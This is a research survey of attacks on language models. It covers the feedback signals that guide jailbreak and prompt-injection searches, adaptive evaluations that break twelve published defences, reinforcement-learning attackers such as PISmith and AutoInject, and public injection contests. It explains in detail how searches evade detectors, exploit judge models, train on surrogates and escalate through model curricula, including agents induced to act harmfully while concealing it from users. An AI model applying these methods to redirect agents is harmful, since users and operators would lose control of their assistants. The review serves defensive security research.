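Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models compare more reliably and are therefore easier to attack this way. Their best evidence comes from images, where the attacker alters pixels until the model no longer recognises, say, a dog. Against Qwen models with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters, a search guided by the model's comparisons succeeded on 5.3%, 21.0% and 47.4% of images. The smallest model always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the two. When the same search used the models' true probabilities instead, it succeeded on 93.0%, 96.5% and 82.5%. The smallest model was therefore easy to fool, and it resisted the comparison-based attack only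 because it could not compare the images.

The pattern is weak outside the Qwen family. The attack succeeded with one more image out of 57 on the larger of two Llama models than on the smaller. It succeeded less often on GPT-5 mini than on GPT-4o mini (35.1% versus 50.8%), and less often on Claude Opus 4 than on Claude Haiku 3.5 (26.3% versus 45.6%). A newer model may make better comparisons and still be harder to fool, and success rates alone don't separate the two effects.

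Anyone who can type to a model can ask it to compare candidate prompts, but the model may refuse. GPT-4o mini consistently refused when the goal was a jailbreak, so the search had no feedback to guide it. The answer also comes from the model alone, so it may not reflect a filter that the operator has placed around it.

### Grades from a judge model

An attacker can instead have a separate language model grade each reply. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) trains an attacker on thousands of graded replies per cycle. It argues that such a judge must give a graded score, because a yes or no gives the attacker too little direction. The judge must also score empty or garbled replies as failures, since some defences work by making the model produce nonsense.

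Judge errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Only about 16% of the attempts it passes are then real successes, so an attacker who stops at the first pass will usually have stopped at a failure.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human ratings of jailbreak replies and found that the judges were close to chance on replies to attacks. As attacks went through more rounds of optimisation, human ratings of harm hardly changed, and judge scores did not rise consistently either. A search may therefore use its queries to exploit quirks of the judge. Methods that sample heavily, such as Best-of-N, benefit most from false positives.

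These errors also change the course of a search, because the attacker uses each grade to choose which text to develop next. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long jailbreak conversations, notes that checking only the final verdicts misses this effect. Measuring it requires running the same attack with different judges, which *ATTCK-R* leaves to future work.

A defence comes close to the missing experiment. *D-Judge* (2026) rewrites the target's replies so that they keep their meaning but mislead the attacker's judge. Against X-Teaming, a multi-turn jailbreak method, it cut the success rate from 72.2% to 17.0%, even when the researchers had warned the judge about rewriting. Part of this drop occurred because the judge gave top grades too early, which ended the attack. When the attacker continued regardless, the rate still fell substantially, from 73.0% to 30.8%, which suggests that the grades had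 been guiding this attacker.

The judge runs on the attacker's side, so this signal is open to anyone who can read the replies.

### The type of failure

A reply can also show why an attempt failed. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing injections and defences, includes an attack that distinguishes three cases. If a defence has blocked or removed the injection, an attacker model rewrites it to be less conspicuous. If the target has ignored the injection, the attacker model makes it more forceful. If the reason is unclear, the attacker model tries to work it out from the reply. This signal has three possible values, so it carries at most 1.6 bits per reply. It indicates which way to change the text, but not how close the attempt came.

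The attack first rewrites the injected instruction using ten strategies, and refines these rewrites only if they all fail. With the small model Qwen3-4B as the target and no defence, it succeeded in 99% of cases on average across 13 datasets, compared with 56% for the plain instruction. Against PISanitizer, which tries to remove injections before the model reads them, the figures were 86% and 11%. Against SecAlign++, which trains the model to resist injections, they were 21% and 4%.

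Geng and colleagues compare the whole attack with fixed injections, so the gain combines the effects of varied starting texts, more attempts and the feedback. The main results don't include a fair test of the feedback, which would run the same number of rewrites with the type of failure chosen at random.

The signal can also mislead. If a defence silently removes the injection and the assistant answers normally, the attacker may conclude that the target ignored the text. The attacker might then make the injection more forceful, which could make it easier for the defence to spot.

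### Success or failure alone

An attacker who sees only the outcome of each attempt faces a sparse reward. Geng and colleagues work around this with ten strategies that supply better starting texts instead of better feedback.

An attacker can turn success-or-failure results into a graded score by sending the same text repeatedly, as the Gemini experiments did, but the score only helps to compare texts that already succeed fairly often. Suppose one text succeeds 10% of the time and another 30%. After 20 attempts with each, the better text has more successes over 92% of the time. If the rates are 1% and 3%, both texts fail all 20 times in 44% of comparisons, and the attacker can't tell them apart.

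### When the assumption holds, and what it costs to break it

Modellers can reasonably assume that an attacker without gradients has a usable signal to guide the search if the attacker can query the target or a faithful copy and starts from texts that already come close to working. Red-teamers testing their own product usually meet these conditions. Someone who plants text in a stranger's calendar can usually get such signals only from a copy.

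Providers can withdraw signals that guide a search, but attackers have often found others. On GPT-4o, comparisons guided the search about as well as the probabilities that providers had been restricting. Removing one signal therefore gives little protection unless the remaining signals are also poor guides.

Each removal also has a downside for legitimate users. Developers use probabilities to judge how confident a model is. Labunets and colleagues object to limits on fine-tuning because datasets of different sizes need different learning rates, and small learning rates often make training more stable. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats loss reports as both indispensable to developers and useful to attackers.

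Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse comparisons that could guide an attack, and detecting long runs of similar queries. Both measures would also affect people who test and improve their own prompts. Rewriting replies to mislead judges takes extra computation and changes the wording for every customer, which would be awkward where exact wording matters, as in code or quotations.

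An operator can easily hide the type of failure by giving the same neutral reply whatever went wrong. But filters also block harmless documents, and the affected users would no longer learn why the assistant had refused. In the PIArena tests without any attack, the average task score fell from 74% to 66% with the filter PromptGuard and to 55% with DataSentinel.

The hardest signal to hide from an attacker is whether the attack worked. A user who attacks a chatbot directly will always see the result, because the chatbot has to show users its replies. The operator can only limit how often each user sends prompts, and a strict limit also restricts the heaviest legitimate users.

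## Experiments: search algorithms and trained attackers against defended models

An attacker with a good signal still needs a search that fits the defence and runs for long enough. In most published tests of defences, researchers instead replayed a fixed set of known injections or ran a general-purpose algorithm with a small budget, and reported that almost nothing got through. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of these defences, adapting their method to each one.

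### Twelve defences

Three of the defences add protective text to the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four place a separate detector before or after the model, and two depend on a secret the attacker is not supposed to know. Ten target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

| Defence | What it does | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
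| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text in the prompt | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by an algorithm | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
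| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instruction | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the data stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| MELON | Reruns the task with a dummy request and compares tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

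Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2%, measured with the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo.

Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best on each defence, but in practice the choice followed the test set. The eight defences tested on AgentDojo faced evolutionary search and human contestants, and the four tested on other sets faced reinforcement learning. Only RPO also faced a gradient attack. The results therefore cannot rank the defences or show which family of attacks is strongest.

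The attackers also had privileges that few outsiders would have. Against the detectors, the search program received the verdict and confidence score after every attempt. The reinforcement-learning attacker read the methods section of the paper that described the defence, and its score depended partly on the probability the target model gave to the wanted output. Knowing the design helped against MELON, which looks for tool calls that appear both in the real run and in a second run where the user's request has been swapped for a harmless summary. The search succeeded on 76% of cases without being told about this, because some texts happened to work only in the real run. Once the attacker knew the design, it quickly found texts that behaved differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%.

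Automatic scoring also sometimes misled the search. In the StruQ test, the attacker wins if the target model prints a specific phrase. The attacker model learned that repeating a string many times earned a high score, but this exploits a general tendency of language models and is not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### What the 1% and the 95% describe

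The most quoted contrast is for Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the two defences that only add or repeat text. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time, though both figures depend on the model being defended. Each cell below gives the result for the fixed attacks first and the search second.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
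|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to a model that its developers had already trained to resist such templates. Without Spotlighting, that model let through only 5%, so most of the apparent protection came from the training. On ordinary models, the fixed attack succeeded in a fifth to a third of cases with or without these defences.

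The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini without a defence, but the search succeeded on 75% of cases. With Spotlighting, the search's success rate fell to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. This holds for the other three models, but on GPT-5 Mini, a drop of 28 points over about 80 cases is unlikely to be sampling error alone. Part of the drop could still be luck, because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that several searches in parallel would raise the rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

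Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, so these results show that the defences can be broken but not how much computing power this takes. They argue that a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

With no defence, the study's search needed a median of 13 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini. The highest median was 110, against MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude cases where all 800 queries failed, so they understate the number of queries needed. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so continuing them helped little, and using the remaining queries to start new searches might have worked better.

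The detectors also made the agent less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks with no defence but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard, the most resistant of the four. Nasr and colleagues didn't test defences in which the agent fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside data. Their attack would have been bound to fail against such defences in most of the chosen cases. The claim that adaptive attacks break current defences therefore doesn't extend to these designs, though Nasr and colleagues note that they suit only a limited range of tasks.

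### Searching anew or training an attacker

The evolutionary search starts over on every case. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes the variations, keeps the same weights throughout, so whatever the search finds against one assistant is lost when it moves to the next. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of the model that writes the attacks. After training on many cases, that model can apply what it learned to new ones, so the computation used for training is spread over all of them.

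AutoInject, from Chen and colleagues' *Learning to Inject*, lies between the two. It uses reinforcement learning, but trains a new copy of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for each pair of user task and attacker task.

Chen and colleagues describe the writing of an injection as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. The state before step $t$ consists of the attacker's goal $g$, the context $c$ and the tokens written so far:

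$$s_t=(g,\,c,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The action $a_t$ is the choice of the next token, which the program appends to the text. After at most 30 tokens the text is complete. The program places it behind a handwritten injection in, say, the calendar entry, runs the assistant and computes a single reward:

$$R=0.7\,r^{\text{sec}}+0.3\,r^{\text{util}}+\gamma\,r^{\text{pref}}.$$

Here $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the assistant carried out the attacker's task and $r^{\text{util}}$ whether it completed the user's. The last term is a second model's estimate of the chance that the new text is better than the best one so far. Its weight $\gamma$ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 as the attacker uses up the budget. Early on, this estimate can therefore count for more than a real success.

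Using the term $r^{\text{util}}$ means assuming that the attacker can see whether the user got what they asked for. Chen and colleagues admit this is a strong assumption. It is realistic for a developer testing their own product or for an attacker working on a copy, but not for the stranger who planted the calendar entry. Nearly all the main results rely on this signal.

On GPT-5-nano, the assistant completed more of the users' tasks under attack (90%) than without an attack (80%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours attack texts that leave the user's task intact. Their counting method probably contributes too. When an attack succeeds, the case counts as intact if any of the successful attempts left the user's task complete. The attacker has up to 260 attempts, while the assistant gets only one chance in a run without an attack.

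AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of the 949 pairs in AgentDojo against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best handwritten template. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. Much of this gain could come from making 260 attempts instead of one. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the method on the 144 banking cases, with the same budget.

| Version | ASR on GPT-4.1-nano | ASR on GPT-5-nano |
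|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison model | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The last row gives results for a small untrained model that writes many texts and keeps the best. It did almost as well as the full method on the easier target. On the harder target, training doubled the success rate, and training and selection together raised it by more than the sum of their separate gains.

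Chen and colleagues also ran their own version of evolutionary search on GPT-5-nano with the same writer, grader and 260 queries. It succeeded on 13.9% of the banking cases, compared with 36.6% for AutoInject. This was no better than the 17.4% that the same small writer achieved without any learning. Evolutionary search depends on a writer that can read past failures and respond sensibly, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak for this. Nasr and colleagues used one of the strongest models of the time as the writer. On two small open models, the two methods were nearly equal, at 42.5% and 40% on one and 35% each on the other. The comparison shows that training helps a weak writer against a fairly hard target, but not whether training beats search when the writer is strong.

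### Why rare successes teach so little

AutoInject and most other trained attackers use a learning rule called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The attacker model writes a group of $K$ texts for the same case, and the rule compares each text's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rule makes texts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and texts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all rewards in a group are equal, every $r_i-\bar r$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

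Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each text has a 0.1% chance of success, and a group contains 15 texts. The chance that a group has no success at all is

$$0.999^{15}\approx 98.5\%.$$

So only about 15 in 1,000 groups give the attacker useful information, and testing those 1,000 groups takes 15,000 queries. The share of useful groups rises to 14% if each text has a 1% chance of success, and to 79% if each has a 10% chance. When nearly every text succeeds, few groups are useful because most have no failures to compare with the successes.

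Useful groups are even rarer when the success rate varies between cases. If the 0.1% average comes from one case in a hundred with a 10% success rate and 99 with none, only 0.8% of groups are useful, and all of them come from the same case.

The few successes also create a second difficulty, which *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls entropy collapse. Entropy measures how varied the attacker model's choice of tokens is. GRPO reinforces the wording of the few texts that happened to work, so the model's output becomes more uniform and it is less likely to find anything different. If the favoured wording is not good enough, the groups go back to containing only failures, and the model has lost the variety it would need to find texts that work.

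Chen and colleagues get around the shortage of successes with the comparison model, which ranks even two failed texts and so keeps the rewards in a group from being identical. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so small differences between failed texts affect training as strongly as real successes do. If the comparisons are unreliable, their errors would mislead the attacker just as strongly.

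RL-Hammer (Wen et al., 2025) trains the attacker on two targets at once, the defended model and an undefended one on which attacks often succeed. The attacker may mostly learn what works on the undefended model.

PISmith changes the learning rule and uses only the defended target. When successes are rare, it rewards the attacker model for keeping its output varied and multiplies the weight of each success by up to five. Without the extra weight, a single success in a group of 15 has an $A_i$ of 3.7, while the 14 failures have $-0.27$ each and together count as much as the success. Yin and colleagues argue that a success shows something that works, whereas a failure only rules out one text. Both adjustments shrink as successes become common.

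The attacker, a model with four billion parameters, trained on 100 question-answering cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller version of MetaSecAlign. It was then tested on 13 datasets, 12 of which it had not seen in training. With one attempt per case, it succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for ordinary GRPO and 48% for RL-Hammer. Training that encouraged variety but gave successes no extra weight reached 57%. Training that gave successes extra weight but did not encourage variety reached 9%, so most of the benefit depended on the attacker continuing to explore.

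These figures may overstate how often the attacks succeed. A language model judged each attack on the 13 datasets and was told to accept any reply that followed the main intent of the injected task. Tests that check what an agent did were harder. On AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded within ten attempts on 78% of cases against GPT-4o mini and 38% against GPT-5-nano. On InjecAgent, which tests only a single decision, its success rate against GPT-5-nano was 100%, and RL-Hammer's was 96%.

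### How the ranking depends on counting costs

Yin and colleagues also counted queries to the defended model over all 1,700 test cases. The search methods they used for comparison were PAIR, the ten-strategy attack from PIArena, and TAP, which refines texts in a tree. The last column in the table divides each total by the approximate number of cases broken, calculated from the average success rate.

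| Method | Queries for training | Queries per case | Total | Average ASR | Queries per broken case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0 | 44 | 74,460 | 16% | about 270 |
| TAP | 0 | 48 | 82,110 | 11% | about 440 |
| Ten strategies | 0 | 114 | 194,140 | 21% | about 540 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 | 13% | about 145 |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 10 | 47,000 | 70% | about 40 |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 | 100% | about 19 |

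For someone testing 1,700 cases, the trained attackers clearly need fewer queries. An attacker interested in a single assistant would need 44 queries with PAIR and 15,010 with PISmith, including training. PISmith's total falls below PAIR's after about 440 cases, and below that of the ten strategies after about 140. These thresholds are lower when the methods are compared by queries per broken case, because the searches failed so often on this target.

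The query count leaves out the compute used to run the attacker's own models. GRPO needs a GPU, while PAIR needs only a text service. It also counts all queries equally, although a trained attacker can make its 15,000 training queries on a copy, then send ten texts to the real system without reading any reply. With the 2% chance of detection per attempt used earlier, ten attempts go unnoticed 82% of the time, compared with 41% for PAIR's 44 queries if they must be made on the live system.

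The comparison also puts search at a disadvantage. PAIR and TAP used the same four-billion-parameter model to write their attacks and ran for a few dozen queries. Nasr and colleagues attacked the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign with a stronger attack-writing model and up to 800 queries, and succeeded on 96% of cases with a median of 37 queries. AutoInject, with its small attack-writing model, succeeded on seven of the 32 hardest cases on that version. The test cases differ too much to rank the attacks, but a defence that seems almost immune to one search can fail quickly against another.

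In these experiments, search also did nearly as well as training against weak defences, but training had a larger advantage against stronger ones. On Qwen3-4B with prompt sandwiching, the ten strategies succeeded on 97% of cases and PISmith, in ten attempts, on 99%. With PIGuard, the rates were 79% and 92%. The gap was widest with Data Sentinel, where the rates were 45% and 63%, though that defence also harms performance on ordinary tasks the most.

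Chen and colleagues also tested whether single texts transfer from one target to others. They trained AutoInject on GPT-5-nano with five cases and at most 260 queries each, and gave RL-Hammer 114 cases and 3,900 queries. On eight cases from all parts of AgentDojo, AutoInject's texts did significantly better than RL-Hammer's on four of five targets, but with so few cases, each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points. The results also varied sharply with the choice of cases. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoInject's texts succeeded 55.8% of the time in this test but 1.7% in another, which kept the attacker's task the same and varied the user's. The attack was also easy to notice in the first test, where the assistant completed only 6.7% of the users' tasks, down from 50% without an attack.

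### Targets that give no successes at all

A better learning rule can help when successes are rare, but not when there are none to learn from. If each text has a one in 100,000 chance of success, 15,000 training queries have an 86% chance of producing no successes. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this the cold-start problem in *Climbing the Hill*. They encountered it on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra. Attackers trained directly on either model, with PISmith or with RL-Hammer, succeeded on none of the test cases.

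Their solution is to train one attacker on a series of models, each harder to attack than the last, using the same learning rule at every stage. Each stage continues training the attacker from the previous one. The increase in difficulty must be small enough that the attacker succeeds at least occasionally on the new model. Before each stage, the researchers therefore test the frozen attacker on the next model, which takes far less compute than a failed training run.

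They tested the attackers on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases about shopping, daily life and the code-hosting site GitHub.

| Training | ASR@10, GPT-5.6-Luna | ASR@10, GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the target | 0% | 0% |
| One easier model first | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| Two easier models first | not applicable | 45.0% |

The attacker from the last row also succeeded on 93.8% of cases when the researchers tested it against Luna again. The choice of the first model to train against made a large difference. An attacker that started with an older, weaker model learned to beat it, but succeeded on only 1.4% of cases after further training on Luna.

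Some of these successes are on GitHub cases that the attacker also trained on. Against Terra, it succeeded within ten attempts on 58.3% of the GitHub cases and 31.7% of the shopping cases. It also had a 29.9% success rate against Terra on AgentDojo, a benchmark it had not trained on.

The attacker's chance of success varied widely between cases. A single attempt on Terra succeeded 18.3% of the time. If every case had that chance, ten attempts would succeed on 87% of cases, but they succeeded on only 45.0%. More texts from the same attacker would therefore help less and less, as the laws of repeated attempts predict when cases vary in difficulty.

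A curriculum like this requires a full training run per stage, but the attacker can then be reused. Without further training, the attacker built for Terra succeeded within ten attempts on 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, 35.5% against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 and 21.8% against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The model it was trained from almost never succeeded against any of them. Another round of training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the attacker's success rate on that model to 82.3%.

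The trained attacker's most worrying result for defenders was against SecOPD, a defence for the open model Qwen3.6-27B that is meant to withstand adaptive attacks. The attacker succeeded in 87.1% of cases without having trained on SecOPD. Evolutionary search with up to 800 attempts had an 8.8% success rate against SecPO, another defence built on the same base model. The two studies used different benchmarks, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a low rate under evolutionary search alone would have given a defender little warning of what a trained attacker could do.

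### Many successes from few ideas

A high success rate doesn't show how many different weaknesses an attacker has found. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few attack patterns because it rewards whatever has already worked.

Chen and colleagues saw this in AutoInject, whose most frequent strings were variants of a nonsense phrase built around one liturgical word. The best variant succeeded on 70 of the 949 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and on two with GPT-5-nano. Chen and colleagues suspect that the phrase came from examples in the attacker model's own instructions, in which case the search amplified something that was there at the start.

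PISmith's reward for variety only partly addresses this. It measures variety in token choice, so an attacker that expresses one idea in many wordings would score well. On the 13 datasets, the attacker model's instructions also prescribed the kind of story to use in every injection, and all the reinforcement-learning methods in that comparison used the same instructions. Their successful injections therefore probably cover a narrow part of prompt space.

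An attacker's training cases can also be too narrow. When Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on three kinds of task instead of one, its single-attempt success rate on Meta-SecAlign-8B rose from 87% to 99%. Adding training cases from a second benchmark raised its success rate within ten attempts against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo from 38% to 75%. The 38% therefore understated how vulnerable GPT-5-nano was, because the first attacker had been trained on too narrow a set of cases.

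Evolutionary search is designed to avoid converging too early. The version Nasr and colleagues used keeps separate pools of texts and reserves places for candidates of different length and wording, so that one successful text can't crowd out the others. It tried many disguises, languages and encodings, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy.

The variety of successful attacks matters most when they are used as training material. Ten thousand injections that share one idea may teach a model to resist that idea and little else. In the 12-defence study, the defences trained on fixed sets of attacks failed in this way. Nasr and colleagues recommend generating the attacks during training instead, so that the attacker has to respond to each improvement in the model. OpenAI does this by training an attacker and several defending models together.

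## Competitions: how people search

Trained attackers tend to settle on a few patterns, while a crowd of people starts from many ideas. The fullest records of how people search come from public contests with cash prizes, three of which tested indirect prompt injection under different rules.

### An email contest with five hurdles

*LLMail-Inject* simulated a user whose assistant could read the inbox and send mail. The user asked only for summaries or facts, and contestants tried to make the assistant send an email the user had not requested. A contestant's email had to reach the model, escape detection, trigger the email tool, and get the assistant to fill in the right recipient and the right content. Contestants knew how the defence worked. They never saw the assistant's reply, but the website showed which of these five conditions each submission had met, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

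In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions across 40 combinations of inbox, model and defence. About 3,000 (0.8%) cleared every hurdle. Getting past one hurdle could make it harder to get past another. The assistant called the email tool in 19% of cases where a defence had flagged the email and in 4% of cases where none had. Part of this gap comes from Spotlighting, a defence that never flags anything and tries to stop the model from acting. But wording forceful enough to make the model act is probably also easier to detect.

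Three of the defences were detectors. A text classifier checked the wording of the email, TaskTracker compared the model's internal state before and after it read the emails, and an LLM judge was a second language model instructed to look for injections. The organisers counted how many submissions each successful team made before its first success. The last column gives the share of teams that succeeded on the fourth and most demanding inbox with GPT-4o mini, among those that tried it. In that inbox, the assistant also had to copy a figure from another email.

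| Defence | Mean submissions before first success | Spread | Spread divided by mean | Teams that succeeded, fourth inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 | 4.8 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 159 | 519 | 3.3 | 44% |
| LLM judge | 506 | 948 | 1.9 | 32% |

Fewer teams beat the judge than beat the classifier, and those that did needed nearly six times as many submissions on average. The averages leave out teams that gave up, so they probably understate the difference.

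### Why the spread is so wide

If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean, but here it is two to five times the mean. *LLMail-Inject* doesn't specify which measure of spread its ± figures are, but if they are standard errors, the standard deviations are even larger.

Unequal skill is the obvious explanation for the spread. Suppose that 93% of teams need 10 submissions on average and the other 7% need 1,140. The overall mean is then 89, far from either group's average, and the standard deviation is about 417. Both are close to the figures for the classifier.

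Learning can have a similar effect when it carries over between combinations. Improving during a single search raises a team's chance of success as it goes, which makes the spread smaller relative to the mean. But teams also reused working texts from one combination on the next. If a team needs 600 submissions for its first combination and then succeeds immediately on nine others, its mean is about 60 and its standard deviation about 180, even if all teams are equally skilled.

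Because only successful teams are counted, a third possibility is that teams differ in patience. Suppose every submission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and 99 of every 100 teams give up after ten failed submissions while the other continues until it succeeds. About half of the successes then come within ten submissions and the other half take about 1,000 on average, so the standard deviation of the number of submissions is 1.7 times the mean. This is nearly the ratio for the judge, even though every submission had the same chance of success.

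The rows of the table also combine four inboxes and two models. Within single inboxes, the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 4.4 for the classifier but only from 1.7 to 1.9 for the judge. So mixing inboxes doesn't explain the spread, though mixing models may contribute. Some submissions also weren't real attempts, because contestants sent harmless emails to see how the defences would react. The published averages can't separate these causes, but they do rule out the assumption that people draw attempts from one pool with one fixed chance of success.

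### A crowd against an algorithm

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, using tasks from AgentDojo. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, but did not know that some versions of a task had a defence. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

These totals count successful submissions, so they are a poor measure of how many different ideas worked. The contest paid $200 for the shortest working text in each challenge, which gave contestants a reason to keep trimming texts that already worked. Success rates per submission are hard to interpret for a similar reason. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model so much more vulnerable. Both versions used the same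 pair of tasks, so contestants may have reused texts that had worked on the undefended version.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. But the human result combines many people's attempts, whereas the search had only one run per scenario. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of success in a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%.

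Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search did, and the search beat the other two. In this contest, a large crowd found attacks that a single run of the algorithm missed, and a very good individual roughly matched the algorithm.

Human attackers sometimes fail too. In the second phase of *LLMail-Inject*, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked texts that resembled earlier successes. None of the 90,916 submissions got past all the defences together on GPT-4o mini. With the first phase's settings, however, the stacked detectors wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 ordinary office emails.

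### Thirteen models in one arena

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a contest with British and American government institutes and several AI developers that covered more models and more kinds of agent than the other two. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply to the user.

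Contestants could try a text and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The same successes therefore give a success rate of 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two Claude models were at 1.0% and 1.3%, and Kimi K2 was at 4.8%. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge were only weakly related to robustness, which is some evidence against the idea that more capable models are easier to attack. Models from the same developer tended to be similarly robust, and Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the difference in robustness to training.

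Only 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants made about 12,000 of them and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). If they had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had a 0.5% chance, they would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. The successes were instead concentrated in a minority of scenarios, as the Beta model predicts when cases differ in difficulty.

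Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a surrogate should therefore choose one that is harder to break than the target.

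Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. That may be true, but the 44 attacks come from only 13 scenarios, and those scenarios may be easy to attack on any model. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which inflates the transfer rates. Attacks that had worked once often failed when the researchers resent them to the same model, so some of the original successes were partly luck.

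### Ideas or strings

Nasr and colleagues hold that attacking language models is like ordinary computer security. If the analogy is right, algorithms should beat people only in the simplest cases. Nasr and colleagues also write that experts routinely outdo automated attacks through creative trial and error. This suggests that people first search among ideas, such as a pretext or a way of disguising who is speaking, and choose the exact string afterwards.

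The winners of *LLMail-Inject* describe their work in much this way. One team tried one idea after another until something worked, then had a language model write new emails with the same structure and different wording. About one in 10 to 15 of these succeeded. Another team, short of time, found it more efficient to settle on a few basic structures than to write a new text for each scenario. A third warned that relying on prompts that already worked had sometimes kept it from exploring alternatives, a problem trained attackers also have.

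The arena offers stronger evidence. Dziemian and colleagues grouped nearly identical successful texts, and the largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 texts in it came from one person, who reused one idea with small changes from case to case. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so a contest with hundreds of entrants may mostly record the ideas of a few dozen people.

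The search space is far smaller when people search over ideas instead of token strings. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and an average attempt used about four of them. There are 17,550 ways to choose four strategies from 27, so specifying one combination takes about 14 bits, compared with 332 bits for a string of 20 tokens. A crowd that makes 270,000 attempts could cover every combination about 15 times.

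But the choice of strategy explains little of the success. The best of the 27 strategies succeeded 4.3% of the time, and most of the others between 3% and 4%. If success depended almost entirely on the idea, these rates should differ much more. The labels may be too coarse to show the differences between ideas, or the wording and the fit with the scenario may matter as much as the strategy. Also, a language model assigned the labels, and prolific contestants weigh heavily on the average of any strategy they favoured.

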